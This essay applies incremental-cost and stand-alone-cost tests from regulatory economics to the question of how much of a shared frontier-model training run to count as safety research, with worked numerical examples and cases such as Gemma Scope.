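# How much of a shared AI training run should count as safety research: incremental-cost and stand-alone-cost bounds

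## The shared training run and the question of who bears its cost

A frontier AI company trains a large model once and then uses it for many purposes. It sells access to the model and uses it to help build stronger models, and some of its staff study it to find out whether it is safe. All of these activities depend on the same training run, so anyone estimating the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety research has to decide whether to count all of that run, part of it, or none. Regulators of railways and telephone networks have long faced a similar problem, because one track or cable serves several groups of customers, and their methods apply reasonably well here.

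### What a developer does with its compute

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first large stage of making one, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The developer adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. By the end, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

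Post-training changes the model's parameters after pretraining. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or sets it tasks and rewards the attempts that score well, until it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Google, for instance, offers its Gemma models in both pretrained and "instruction-tuned" versions, the latter for chat.

Two branches of safety research matter most here. Interpretability research tries to work out which patterns inside a model stand for which ideas, and how they lead to the output. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces a set of research tools, gives a practical reason for this work: it is hard to find out why a model misbehaves when nobody can see its inner workings. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and to catch them when they do not. A typical experiment deliberately trains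 a bad habit into a model, then tests whether a method detects or removes it. Both branches need a model to study, often a capable one, since some behaviors show up only in larger models. Capability work, by contrast, is research and training meant to make models more able.

Compute, short for computing power, is measured in several units. The most physical is the number of arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, therefore took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Companies find it easier to count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, would have every company log its workloads in chip-hours and record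 the type of chip for each entry. The type matters because a new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one.

Financial accounts use dollars. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and spreads its workloads over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. With such a mix of chips, the choice of unit alone can change the safety share. For example, a safety team that works mostly on older chips will have a larger share of the chip-hours than of the operations.

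### From a finished model to a result

An actual project makes it easier to see where the shared compute stops. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, built a set of interpretability tools at Google DeepMind for the Gemma 2 models. The tools are sparse autoencoders. At each layer of a language model, the state of the computation for a given token is a long list of numbers, the activations, and a single number in the list rarely means anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a mixture of a few entries from a much longer dictionary. If *x* is the list of activations, the encoder computes

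f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

a list many times longer than *x* in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the original,

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀ small. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the number of nonzero entries in f(x). When this works, an entry corresponds to something recognizable. Google DeepMind shows an entry from the later Gemma 3 models that responds to the language of online scams.

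The project starts with the finished Gemma 2 models, which have about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their pretraining is shared compute. Gemma 2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and outside companies can build products on the same files that the interpretability team studied.

Next the team ran text through the finished models and saved the activations at three points in each layer. Each autoencoder needed activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. The saved data took up about 20 pebibytes, and Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. No product needed these passes through the model, so they count as direct safety compute, which is compute that only safety research uses.

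Training the autoencoders came next and is also a direct cost. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one autoencoder per layer as the standard approach, which means dozens or even hundreds for a deep model. Gemma Scope went further, with more than 400 in its main release, or over 2,000 counting variants that differ only in sparsity. Based on figures in the Gemma Scope paper, training a single mid-sized autoencoder takes roughly a day on eight of Google's older chips, or some 195 chip-hours. This assumes 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, which makes just under 2 million steps of 45 milliseconds each. The whole project used more than 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute, or upwards of 6 × 10²² operations.

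To test the result, the team put the autoencoders' reconstructions back into the running model and measured how much worse its predictions became. A test set of about 2 million tokens was enough, a tiny fraction of the billions used in training.

The successor project also depends on post-training. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built tools for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. For the instruction-tuned models, they generated answers to prompts from public datasets, then adjusted autoencoders they had already trained on the pretrained versions. The tools for these models therefore depend on two shared stages, pretraining and post-training, with direct compute only at the end. The direct work has still grown. Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

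In both projects, the costs that come after the model is finished are direct and can be logged. The earlier costs are shared, because they also support products and capability work. This division is fairly clean for interpretability. It can be less clear when an alignment team tries out a new post-training method. The team may find that the method also makes the model more useful, and then part of its own experiments begins to look shared.

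### Direct, common and joint costs

Accountants call a cost direct when they can trace it to one activity. They call costs that several activities share common or joint, and many writers use these two terms interchangeably, but the difference is useful here. A common cost is the cost of an input that activities share in proportions the firm can change, such as an office building where either of two departments can take over a floor from the other. A joint cost is the cost of a process that yields its outputs together in fixed proportions, such as slaughtering a steer, which yields one carcass and one hide.

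If one department in the office building grew and the other stayed the same, the cost of the extra space the firm needed would plausibly belong to the department that grew. The cost of slaughtering the steer can't be assigned this way, because more hides always come with more beef.

A developer's stock of chips behaves like the office building. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", a phrase quoted by Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a developer should fund safety research. Gan's model gives capability research the share *x* of the pool, safety research *s* and customers *i*, and requires that

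x + s + i = 1.

If every unit of compute is assigned exactly one use, its cost cannot be shared between capability and safety research. A chip-hour spent on pretraining in March is counted as capability research and never reclassified, even if the safety team spends the whole summer studying the resulting model. The one-use assumption is a fair description of chips while they are running, and it suits Gan's question of whether extra safety compute should come out of customers' share or out of capability research.

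The pretraining run resembles the steer more than the building. One run produces one set of parameters, which serves as both a model to sell and a model to study. The developer cannot adjust the run to get a little more of one and a little less of the other.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because only one tanner can buy a given hide, whereas any number of researchers and customers can use a finished model at the same time without leaving less for each other. Copying the parameters costs almost nothing. Running the copies uses compute, but that compute is separate from the training run, and the developer can attribute it to whoever runs them.

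The training run does not determine how much commercial use or research follows it. One developer might serve a billion people and do no interpretability research, while another might train a model purely to study it. Accountants often split a joint cost by weight, volume or sales value, but there is no good equivalent for a model. One could compare the number of tokens that researchers and customers process, but that ratio measures how heavily each group uses the model after training and has no effect on what the run cost.

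So the run is best thought of as an unusual joint cost, because everyone can use its output in full. The exception is the cost of changes to the run that safety staff sometimes request, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training text, saving copies of the model at intermediate points, or training a few smaller versions for comparison. The developer can at least estimate how much these changes add, and that amount is attributable to safety research however the rest of the cost is divided.

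### Why anyone wants a number

This matters mainly because many people now ask developers to commit a share of their resources to safety. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by mid-2023 to alignment work. Gan lists other demands, including a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The reasoning behind all of these is similar. Compute is scarce and countable, so the amount a company gives to safety research is better evidence of its priorities than a statement of principles.

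Disclosure has also started. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, and Gan cites the company's estimate that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety.

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to disclose regularly how they use their compute, with an independent auditor to verify the disclosures. An example in the 2026 blog version of their *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* gives 19 percent of compute to serving customers, 4 percent to classifiers that guard against misuse, 64 percent to capabilities research, and 4 percent to other research, and leaves 7 percent idle. The example has no line for a training run that both capability and safety researchers depend on. It does make a small allowance for overlap elsewhere by marking the customer traffic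 that the company later trains on.

The amount of compute that counts as safety research can depend heavily on how the pretraining run is allocated. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in a year, with 30 going to the pretraining run, 35 to other capability work, 30 to customers and 5 to the safety team's own experiments. If none of the run is allocated to safety research, safety research's share is 5 percent. If the run is divided equally among safety research, capability work and customers, the share is 15 percent. If all of the run is allocated to safety research, on the argument that the safety team could not have worked without the model, the share is 35 percent. The developer used its compute in the same way in all three cases, but under a legal minimum of 10 percent it would be in breach by the first method and compliant by the other two.

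Should safety research bear none of the run's cost or a specific share of it, or can we defend only a range, with no figure inside it better than another? Regulatory economics offers two relevant tests. One sets a floor at the cost an activity adds, and the other sets a ceiling at what the activity would cost on its own. Both were designed for prices and revenues. A regulator would compare what a telephone company earned from one service with what that service cost, to see whether some customers were subsidizing others.

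A safety team sells nothing, so the comparison has to replace revenue with the attributed share, the part of total compute that an accounting rule assigns to safety research. The arithmetic still works, but the incentives change. A customer who is charged too much of a shared cost has good reason to complain. If a developer assigns too much of the run to safety research, nobody's bill goes up and the safety team gets no more compute. The developer just looks more careful than it is, and any required minimum share becomes easier to meet.

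## How the two tests work

The economist Gerald Faulhaber's 1975 paper "Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises" is about companies that sell several services from shared equipment. Rivals often accuse such companies of overcharging customers who have no alternative and using the money to sell something else too cheaply. Faulhaber defined cross-subsidy in a way that can be checked against a company's costs. A service receives a cross-subsidy if its customers pay less than the cost it adds to the company, and it provides one if they pay more than it would cost to serve them alone. Baseman (1981), in *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets*, traces the idea to cooperative game theory, which studies how groups share the costs or gains of acting together. The customers of each service are the players, and their payments are their shares of the total cost.

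The paper became a standard reference for regulators. Thirty years later, Faulhaber (2005) wrote in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that people had often misunderstood and misapplied both tests, and he set out to correct the most common errors. Applying the tests takes more care when a firm has more than two services, and an AI developer's compute has at least three relevant uses: capability work, interpretability and alignment.

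### The floor and the ceiling

Let N stand for all the categories of work that a developer does, and let S stand for any group of them, which may be a single category. A cost function C gives the least total cost of doing one group's work and nothing else. C(N) is then the cost of everything, and C(N without S) is the cost of everything except the work in S. The bounds on the group's share are

floor of S = C(N) − C(N without S),

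ceiling of S = C(S).

The floor is the group's incremental cost, the amount by which the total would fall if the group's work stopped. The ceiling is its stand-alone cost. If x(S) is the group's attributed share, the group passes both tests when

C(N) − C(N without S) ≤ x(S) ≤ C(S).

Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses the ceiling to find the source of a cross-subsidy and the floor to find its recipient. If safety research's share of compute costs is below the floor, capability work is charged for costs that exist only because of safety research. If the share is above the ceiling, safety research is charged more than it would have cost an organization that did only safety research.

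*Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) gives the example of two phone apps that request the user's location at almost the same moment. The phone switches on its GPS sensor once, so working out how much battery each app used means dividing that drain between them. Under the stand-alone-cost ceiling, no app is assigned more battery use than it would have if it ran alone. Under the incremental-cost floor, if one of the apps also keeps the screen bright, its share must include at least the extra power for the screen.

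Incremental cost covers the whole of a category, including the fixed cost of having it at all. Haller, Jaag and Trinkner (2019), in *Funding Universal Services*, a working paper on Swiss postal regulation, spell this out for a company that sells two services and breaks even. Revenue from a service must satisfy

p·q ≥ c·q + F,

where p is the price, q the quantity sold, c the variable cost of each unit and F the fixed cost that belongs to that service alone. Only when F is zero can a regulator simply compare the price with the unit cost. An interpretability program has a large F, which for Gemma Scope included collecting and storing the activations. The cost of training one more autoencoder would therefore be much too low a floor for the program.

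### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends 1,000 units of compute on a pretraining run. Capability work takes another 300, interpretability 40 and alignment 20. Interpretability and alignment also share tools that took 30 units to build and that capability work doesn't need. The total is 1,390. These figures are invented, and they leave out the compute used to serve customers.

Suppose also that any of the three categories, working alone, would need the same run. Interpretability by itself would then cost 1,000 for the run, 30 for the tools and 40 for its own experiments, or 1,070. Without interpretability, the developer would still need the run and the tools, and would save only the 40. The same reasoning gives the bounds for every other group:

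| Group | Floor (cost it adds) | Ceiling (cost alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 300 | 1,300 |
| Interpretability | 40 | 1,070 |
| Alignment | 20 | 1,050 |
| Interpretability and alignment | 90 | 1,090 |
| Capability work and interpretability | 340 | 1,370 |
| Capability work and alignment | 320 | 1,350 |

The fourth row covers safety research as a whole. If it stopped, the developer would still spend 1,300 on the run and capability work, so the floor is 1,390 − 1,300 = 90, or 6.5 percent of the total. If safety research were the only activity, it would cost 1,090, so the ceiling is 78.4 percent. Any share between those figures passes both tests. If safety researchers could use something cheaper than the full run, the ceiling would fall and the floor would stay at 90.

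For this question, both bounds have to be calculated as of a date before the run, because they assume that the developer could still avoid every cost. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 791.90 Subsidy Tests*, a state rule on subsidies between services, sets the floor at "long-run service incremental cost". Economists use "long-run" for a period long enough to change everything, including equipment the firm already owns. If an accountant calculated the bounds after the run had finished, the 1,000 spent on it could no longer be avoided, so it would drop out of every incremental and stand-alone cost. Safety research would then have a floor and a ceiling of 90, and the cost of the run would be assigned to no one.

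The figures in the table are also harder to get than they look. A developer can observe only one value of the cost function, the 1,390 it spent. The other values are costs for hypothetical companies, which Balkanski and colleagues regard as the main practical obstacle to cost sharing in general. Compute logs help with the 300, the 40, the 20 and the 30, but not with deciding what size of run each category would have needed alone.

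### Why one group's ceiling is another group's floor

The rows of the table match up in pairs. Capability work has a ceiling of 1,300, safety research has a floor of 90, and the two add up to 1,390. Interpretability's ceiling of 1,070 and the floor of 320 for the other two categories also make 1,390. This happens for any cost function. If the shares add up to the total cost, then x(S) = C(N) − x(N without S), and so

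x(S) ≤ C(S) exactly when C(N) − x(N without S) ≤ C(S),

which is the same as x(N without S) ≥ C(N) − C(S).

The right-hand side of the last line is the cost that the other categories add to S, which is their floor. A group therefore stays within its ceiling exactly when the rest of the developer's work meets its floor. This means that the complaint that safety research bears too little is the same as the complaint that capability work bears too much. An auditor who has checked every group's ceiling doesn't need to check the floors.

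The proof assumes that the shares add up to the total, but in real accounts they may not. Suppose a company counts the whole run as safety research in its safety report and as capability work in its report to investors. Safety research is then assigned 1,090 and capability work 1,300. Both figures are within their bounds, but they add up to 2,390, which is 1,000 more than the company used. Or suppose the company assigns each team only the compute that the team logged for itself, 300, 40 and 20, and leaves the run and the common tools in a line marked "shared". Every group is then far below its ceiling, but safety research is assigned only 60, which is below its floor of 90.

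Regulators face a similar problem with a profitable company. Because its revenues exceed its costs, it can charge one group of customers more than their stand-alone cost without charging any other group less than its incremental cost. Haller and colleagues cite a European Commission rule under which cross-subsidy exists only if one service brings in less than its incremental cost and another brings in more than its stand-alone cost.

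The proof also requires both tests to use the same cost function, and an old dispute shows how easily that condition can be violated. Baseman imagines a company with a legal monopoly over one service and competitors in another. It spends 50 on shared equipment and another 20 on each service, for a total of 90. A specialist firm could provide either service for 40, so joint production is inefficient: two specialists would cost only 80. Baseman nevertheless calculates that the competitive service adds only 20 to the company's costs, because the company would spend 70 to provide the monopoly service alone. The company can therefore charge 35 for the competitive service, pass the incremental-cost test and undercut the specialist. The monopoly customers pay the remaining 55, although a specialist could have served them for 40.

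The two tests should agree, but the floor seems to hold while the ceiling fails because the calculations use different costs for the monopoly service alone. The floor uses the company's own cost of 70, and the ceiling uses the specialist's cost of 40. If both use 40, the competitive service adds 90 − 40 = 50, so a price of 35 also fails the floor.

The economist William Baumol defended the incremental-cost test in a comment printed with Baseman's chapter. If a regulator made the company charge the full average cost of 45 for each service, the specialist would take the competitive market by charging 40. The monopoly customers would then have to pay the company's whole remaining cost of 70, which is worse for them than paying 55. In Baumol's view, the harm came from granting an inefficient company a monopoly, and with free entry the company would lose both markets.

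Baumol is right about what happens if the monopoly and the company's methods are fixed, but if someone else could do the job for 40, then 55 is too much, as Baseman says. They differ on what counts as the alternative, and the same question arises for safety research. Its stand-alone cost could mean the cost of doing the research the way the developer works now, or the cost of the cheapest way to get the same research done. The formulas above use the cheapest way on both sides, because otherwise they can contradict each other.

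### Why single categories are not enough

Suppose the developer in the example attributes 50 to interpretability, 30 to alignment and the remaining 1,310 to capability work. Interpretability is above its floor of 40, alignment above its floor of 20, and capability work far above its floor of 300. An auditor who checked each category's floor would approve the accounts.

But the two safety categories together bear 80, which is below their group floor of 90. Stopping either interpretability or alignment alone would save nothing on the tools, because the other would still need them. The 30 units for the tools are therefore in neither category's own floor, and the auditor counts them only when considering stopping both. These accounts assign 10 of those units to each safety category and the last 10 to capability work, which never uses the tools. As a result, capability work bears 1,310, when it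 could have been done alone for 1,300.

With three categories, an auditor could have caught this by checking the ceilings of single categories as well as their floors, because a pair falls below its floor exactly when the remaining category exceeds its ceiling. With four categories, this shortcut can fail, and only a test of pairs finds the problem. For example, suppose capability work is split into product training, which takes 120, and research on the next model, which takes 100, with another 80 for training environments that both use. Attributing 700 to product training, 610 to next-model research, 50 to interpretability and 30 to alignment keeps each category above its own floor (120, 100, 40 and 20) and below its own ceiling (1,200, 1,180, 1,070 and 1,050). But the two safety categories together bear 80, which is below their joint floor of 90, and the two capability categories together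 bear 1,310, which is above their joint ceiling of 1,300.

Familiar accounting rules can fail in this way too. *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (2023) deals with the services that keep an electricity grid stable when a power plant suddenly fails. Dividing the bill in proportion to each plant's stand-alone cost keeps every plant within its ceiling, but smaller plants can still subsidize bigger ones. Suppose the grid only has to prepare for the loss of its largest plant, and the stand-alone costs are 100 for a large plant and 10 for each of two small ones. The total bill is 100, since preparations for the large plant also cover the small ones. The proportional rule charges each small plant about 8.3, which is less than 10, but together they pay 16.7, when covering both without the large plant would cost only 10.

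The Illinois rule applies the incremental-cost test to single services and then, in a separate clause, to groups of services. Haller and colleagues likewise note that Faulhaber's floor applies to every possible group. Leaving out the empty group and the whole, n categories form 2ⁿ − 2 groups, which is 6 for three categories, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. Most of these groups will be uninteresting. The ones to check are those whose members use something that no category outside the group uses.

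### The core of the cost game

Game theorists have a name for the set of allocations that pass every one of these tests. They call it the core. Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, define the core of a cost game as all the allocations for which

x(N) = C(N), and x(S) ≤ C(S) for every group S smaller than N.

The definition includes only the ceilings, but as the proof above shows, the floors come with them.

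On the usual interpretation, an allocation in the core gives no group a reason to leave. If a group's members pay more than C(S), they would do better to do the work by themselves. Baseman's monopoly customers have a reason to leave but can't, because the law gives them only one supplier. Similarly, a safety team can't take its part of the budget and train a model elsewhere. So the core is useful here as a standard for judging accounts, but it would be a poor guide to how the teams will behave.

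In the worked example, each category pays its own direct cost. Interpretability and alignment can split the 30 for the tools in any way, and all three categories can split the 1,000 for the run in any way, as long as no share is negative. Every such allocation passes every test, because no group pays more than the full cost of the things its members use, which is the most the tests allow. In this example, every allocation that passes all the tests also has this form. Capability work pays its direct cost of 300 and some part of the run, and the safety categories pay their direct costs, the tools and the rest of the run. A cross-subsidy therefore arises here only if a category pays for something it doesn't use or pays less than its own direct cost.

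Balkanski and colleagues call a cost function a coverage function when a group pays once for each input that at least one member needs. The cost of adding a category then never rises when others are already present. Interpretability adds 1,070 if it comes first, 70 if capability work is already there, since the run is paid for, and 40 if alignment is there as well. Balkanski and colleagues state that the core of such a function always contains at least one allocation, which can be found by putting the categories in any order and charging each the cost it adds when it joins.

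If capability work comes first, then interpretability, then alignment, the charges are 1,300, 70 and 20, so safety research is charged 90, its floor. In the reverse order, alignment is charged 1,050, interpretability 40 and capability work 300, so safety research is charged 1,090, its ceiling. Both allocations use the same costs, and both are in the core. The Shapley value averages each activity's charges over all possible orders.

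### When every division fails

For some cost functions the core is empty, meaning that every way of dividing the total cost charges some group of categories more than its stand-alone cost and the remaining categories less than the cost they add.

With two categories, this happens only when working together costs more than working apart. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) notes that with two players, a core allocation exists exactly when there is no such penalty, but that this equivalence fails with more than two. Baseman's company is a two-player example. It spends 90 on services that specialists could provide for 40 each, and 90 can't be divided into two parts of 40 or less.

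With three categories, the core can be empty even when sharing never costs more than working separately. Suppose three research teams each need a test cluster, and a cluster costs 60 and has room for two teams. One or two teams need one cluster, but three teams need two, which cost 120. An equal division charges each team 40, so any two of them pay 80 for work they could do together for 60. No other division works either. Each pair must pay at most 60, so the three pairs' payments add up to at most 180. That sum counts every team twice, so the three teams can pay at most 90 of the 120. Zou and colleagues define the cost of stability as the gap between the total cost and the most that the members can pay without any group paying more than its stand-alone cost. Here the gap is 30, and someone from outside would have to cover it.

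The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which *Analysis of Solar Energy Aggregation under Various Billing Mechanisms* (2017) applies to sharing energy costs, generalizes the argument about the three pairs. Each group gets a weight, and the weights of the groups containing any one member must add up to 1. The core has at least one allocation if and only if no such weights make the weighted sum of the groups' costs less than C(N). In the cluster example, a weight of one half on each pair gives 90, which is less than 120, so the core is empty.

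Limited capacity can also leave the core empty in practice. *Fair cost allocation for ridesharing services* (2019) has an example with three passengers in which the core is empty, but giving the vehicles more seats makes a stable division possible. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) reports that the core can also be empty when customers share the cost of one delivery round trip. If the distance between two stops is the same in both directions, a stable division always exists for up to five customers but may not exist for six or more. If distances depend on direction, a stable division may not exist even for four.

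A trained model has no capacity limit, so a developer that adds another team doesn't have to train a second model. The worked example is a long way from an empty core. The ceilings of its three pairs, 1,090, 1,370 and 1,350, add up to 3,810, and half of that is 1,905. Friction from sharing, such as security procedures and queues for chips, could therefore add up to 515 units to the bill, and there would still be a way to divide it without overcharging anyone. This assumes that the teams would avoid all of that friction by working separately. An empty core is more likely for the hardware around the model, because clusters fill up and the developer has to buy another.

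### Why the tests leave a range

If the core contains two different allocations, it contains infinitely many. Each test limits a sum of shares, so any weighted average of two allocations that pass will also pass. The allocations that charge safety research 90 and 1,090 both pass, so the one halfway between them, which charges it 590, does too. An accountant can therefore move the run's cost from one category to another a unit at a time and still pass every test.

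More careful measurement would not narrow this range, because every cost in the example is already known exactly. The run costs 1,000 whether one category needs it or all three do, so nothing in the cost function assigns a particular part of that 1,000 to a particular category. The 90 and the 1,090 are answers to two different questions about what would happen if some of the work stopped, and no third question of that kind has the right share as its answer.

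The tests sometimes leave only one allocation. *Cost Sharing with Hidden Time Flexibility* (2026) gives an example with three customers who can receive a service during the hours 0 to 2, 1 to 4 and 3 to 5. A visit costs F and can serve everyone available at that moment. The middle customer overlaps with both of the others, so two visits, costing 2F, are enough for all three. One visit could serve the first two customers, so they can pay at most F between them, and the third must pay at least F. A visit for the third customer alone would also cost F, so the third pays exactly F. By the same reasoning, the first customer pays F, and the middle customer pays nothing. This is the only allocation in the core. The Shapley value falls outside it because it charges the first two customers 7F/6 together.

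If the first customer is available only from 0 to ½ and the third only from 3½ to 5, the first no longer overlaps with anyone and pays F for a visit alone. The other two share the second visit and can divide its cost in any proportion. There is now a range of answers instead of a single one because the middle customer has lost a possible partner.

The pretraining run resembles that second visit. In the example, no category could get a model for less, alone or with a partner, so the three can divide the 1,000 in any way. Cheaper alternatives would narrow the range of possible divisions, in the extreme to a single one.

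Choosing a single figure requires another principle. One candidate is the nucleolus, which *Fair cost allocation for ridesharing services* describes as the center of the core whenever the core contains any allocations. The nucleolus makes the smallest gap between any group's payment and its ceiling as large as possible. If allocations tie, it does the same for the next smallest gap, and so on. When capability work and safety research are the only two categories, the nucleolus splits the run in half, and safety research bears 590, or 42.4 percent of the total.

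If interpretability and alignment are separate categories, the nucleolus divides the 1,030 units of shared cost equally among the three categories, about 343 each, on top of their direct costs of 300, 40 and 20. Interpretability and alignment together then bear about 747 units, or 53.7 percent of the total. The safety share is 11 percentage points higher than when the two were a single category, although the developer has done the same work with the same compute. The floor and ceiling for safety research as a whole stay at 90 and 1,090, since neither depends on how the work is divided within the group.

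## The view that safety research should carry none of the run

The incremental-only view assigns safety research the lowest figure that passes the tests. In the worked example, that is the 90 units that safety research adds, or 6.5 percent of the total, and capability work bears the cost of the whole run. Safety research is charged for its own experiments and tools and for any change to the run that safety staff asked for, but not for the model it studies.

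### The case for counting only the added cost

Suppose Google had closed its interpretability team before it trained Gemma 2. It would have saved the compute for the team's autoencoders, but it would probably have trained the same models at the same pretraining cost, since outside developers build on them. On a smaller scale, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That saves compute on future tools, but it gives Google no reason to make the next Gemma run smaller.

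The low figure is also hard to inflate. Suppose the developer in the worked example doubles its pretraining run from 1,000 to 2,000 units and changes nothing else. If the run is split equally between capability work and safety research, safety research's share rises from 42.4 to 45.6 percent, although the safety research hasn't changed. If safety research bears only its added cost, its share falls from 6.5 to 3.8 percent, because the same 90 units are now part of a larger total. Under this second method, a developer can't present ever larger training runs as growing investments in safety.

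European telephone regulation has a rule of this kind. When a customer of one network calls a customer of another, the second network charges the first for connecting the call, a service known as call termination. The person receiving the call doesn't pay that charge and has little reason to care how high it is, so the second network can easily overcharge. The European Commission's *Regulatory Treatment of Fixed and Mobile Termination Rates in the EU* (2009) recommended that national regulators use the floor formula to set the actual price, basing it only on avoidable cost, which is the long-run cost that an efficient operator would save by not providing termination for other companies.

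A network gains from a high estimate of its termination costs, just as an AI developer gains from a high estimate of its safety spending. A rule that admits only avoidable costs gives both less room to raise their estimates.

### Work that helps both safety and capability

Incremental cost is easiest to apply when each piece of work has one purpose. Two proposals of 17 November 2026 address work that serves both safety and capabilities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability compute, even if it also helps safety. Under their rule, the whole pretraining run is capability compute, however many safety researchers later study the model. Westover and Sheffield would rather misclassify safety work as capability work than the reverse, which favors the same classification.

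Both proposals are meant to limit capability work, and for that purpose it makes sense to be strict about what counts as safety research. A developer that can label work as safety research when it makes its models stronger can evade the limit, whereas counting some real safety research against the limit may slightly reduce that research, which is a loss but doesn't defeat the policy. When the aim is to measure a developer's safety effort, the same strictness produces an undercount. It is therefore reasonable to borrow the proposals' rules for sorting work into categories, but their reasons for being strict don't automatically apply.

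Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a similar rule for another purpose, which is deciding what counts toward legal limits on training compute. Some laws impose duties on models whose training compute passes a threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. They would let developers leave an activity out of that count if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society and it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material from the training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. They consider pretraining to be principally meant to make models more capable. They also worry about "safetywashing", or passing off capability work as safety work, and suggest that regulators require an auditable justification for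 every exemption.

These sorting rules don't always give the incremental cost. Suppose the alignment team's 20 units of experiments in the worked example turn out to make the model slightly better at programming. Dean and Larsen's rule would move those 20 units to capability work and leave safety research with 70. But if the developer ran the experiments only for safety, stopping safety research would still save 90. Safety research's share would then be below its floor, and capability work would be charged for experiments that were run only for safety. Anthropic's published figure, which also leaves out dual-purpose work, may be too low for the same reason.

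The floor for safety research therefore depends less on whether the experiments also affect capability than on whether the developer would have run them anyway. It excludes experiments the product team would have paid for, because those are a shared cost, and includes the rest, even if the product team was pleased with the results.

### What safety research has added in practice

Gemma Scope, the set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, shows that a developer can measure the added cost of a large project. Lieberum and colleagues used about 15 percent as much compute as Google needed to train Gemma 2 9B, the middle-sized model of the family. That figure covers the autoencoders but not the training of the model itself. If the team had included the Gemma 2 9B run, the project would have appeared to use nearly eight times as much compute.

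Gemma 2 9B learned partly from labels produced by another model, a technique known as distillation. The 15 percent figure leaves out the compute used to generate those labels. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should count such work, including the training of the "teacher" model, because they could otherwise make a model appear to have taken much less compute than it did. Counting it would make the run bigger and Gemma Scope's percentage smaller.

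The percentage is high partly because Gemma 2 9B is a small model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, with 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters active for any one token. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Gemma Scope's 6 × 10²² operations would be roughly 2 percent of that. Tools for a model of Beam's size would take more compute than tools for Gemma 2, so the real ratio would be higher. Still, a percentage from one model can't serve as a standard for others.

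McDougall and colleagues give no total for the compute used on Gemma Scope 2, but they explain one reason it grew. Some of the newer tools work on several layers of the model at once, and with a straightforward implementation the arithmetic grows with the square of the number of layers. Going from one layer to four would multiply it by about 16. The team calculated only with the few nonzero entries, which made the growth roughly linear, so four layers take about 4 times the arithmetic of one.

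A less skillful team could thus report four times as much safety compute for the same tool. The Commission's telephone rule prevents this by using the costs of an efficient operator, so that a network can't raise its charges by being wasteful. An incremental-only rule for safety research would need a similar standard, so that compute wasted by inefficient code doesn't count as a contribution to safety.

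Smaller projects can itemize their compute in more detail. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate one step of a model's computation. Training five of them on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. With the single-layer runs, trials of different settings and evaluations, the listed total is between 900 and 1,000 H200-hours. Counting only those five transcoders would therefore miss about six-sevenths of the H200 time. The evaluations also took several thousand CPU-hours and at least 50,000 calls to Claude, Anthropic's model, as a judge. A log of the researchers' own chips would leave out the compute behind those calls, although the project caused it.

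Safety research sometimes requires its own pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models given safety measures at different points in their training, which means training a new model for each variant. Pretraining each 1.7-billion-parameter variant took 32 Nvidia H100 chips six to seven days, or about 4,600 to 5,400 chip-hours. Fine-tuning took four chips about four hours, or about 16 chip-hours. Under the incremental-only view, all of this compute would count as safety research, including the pretraining, because no one would have trained these variants otherwise.

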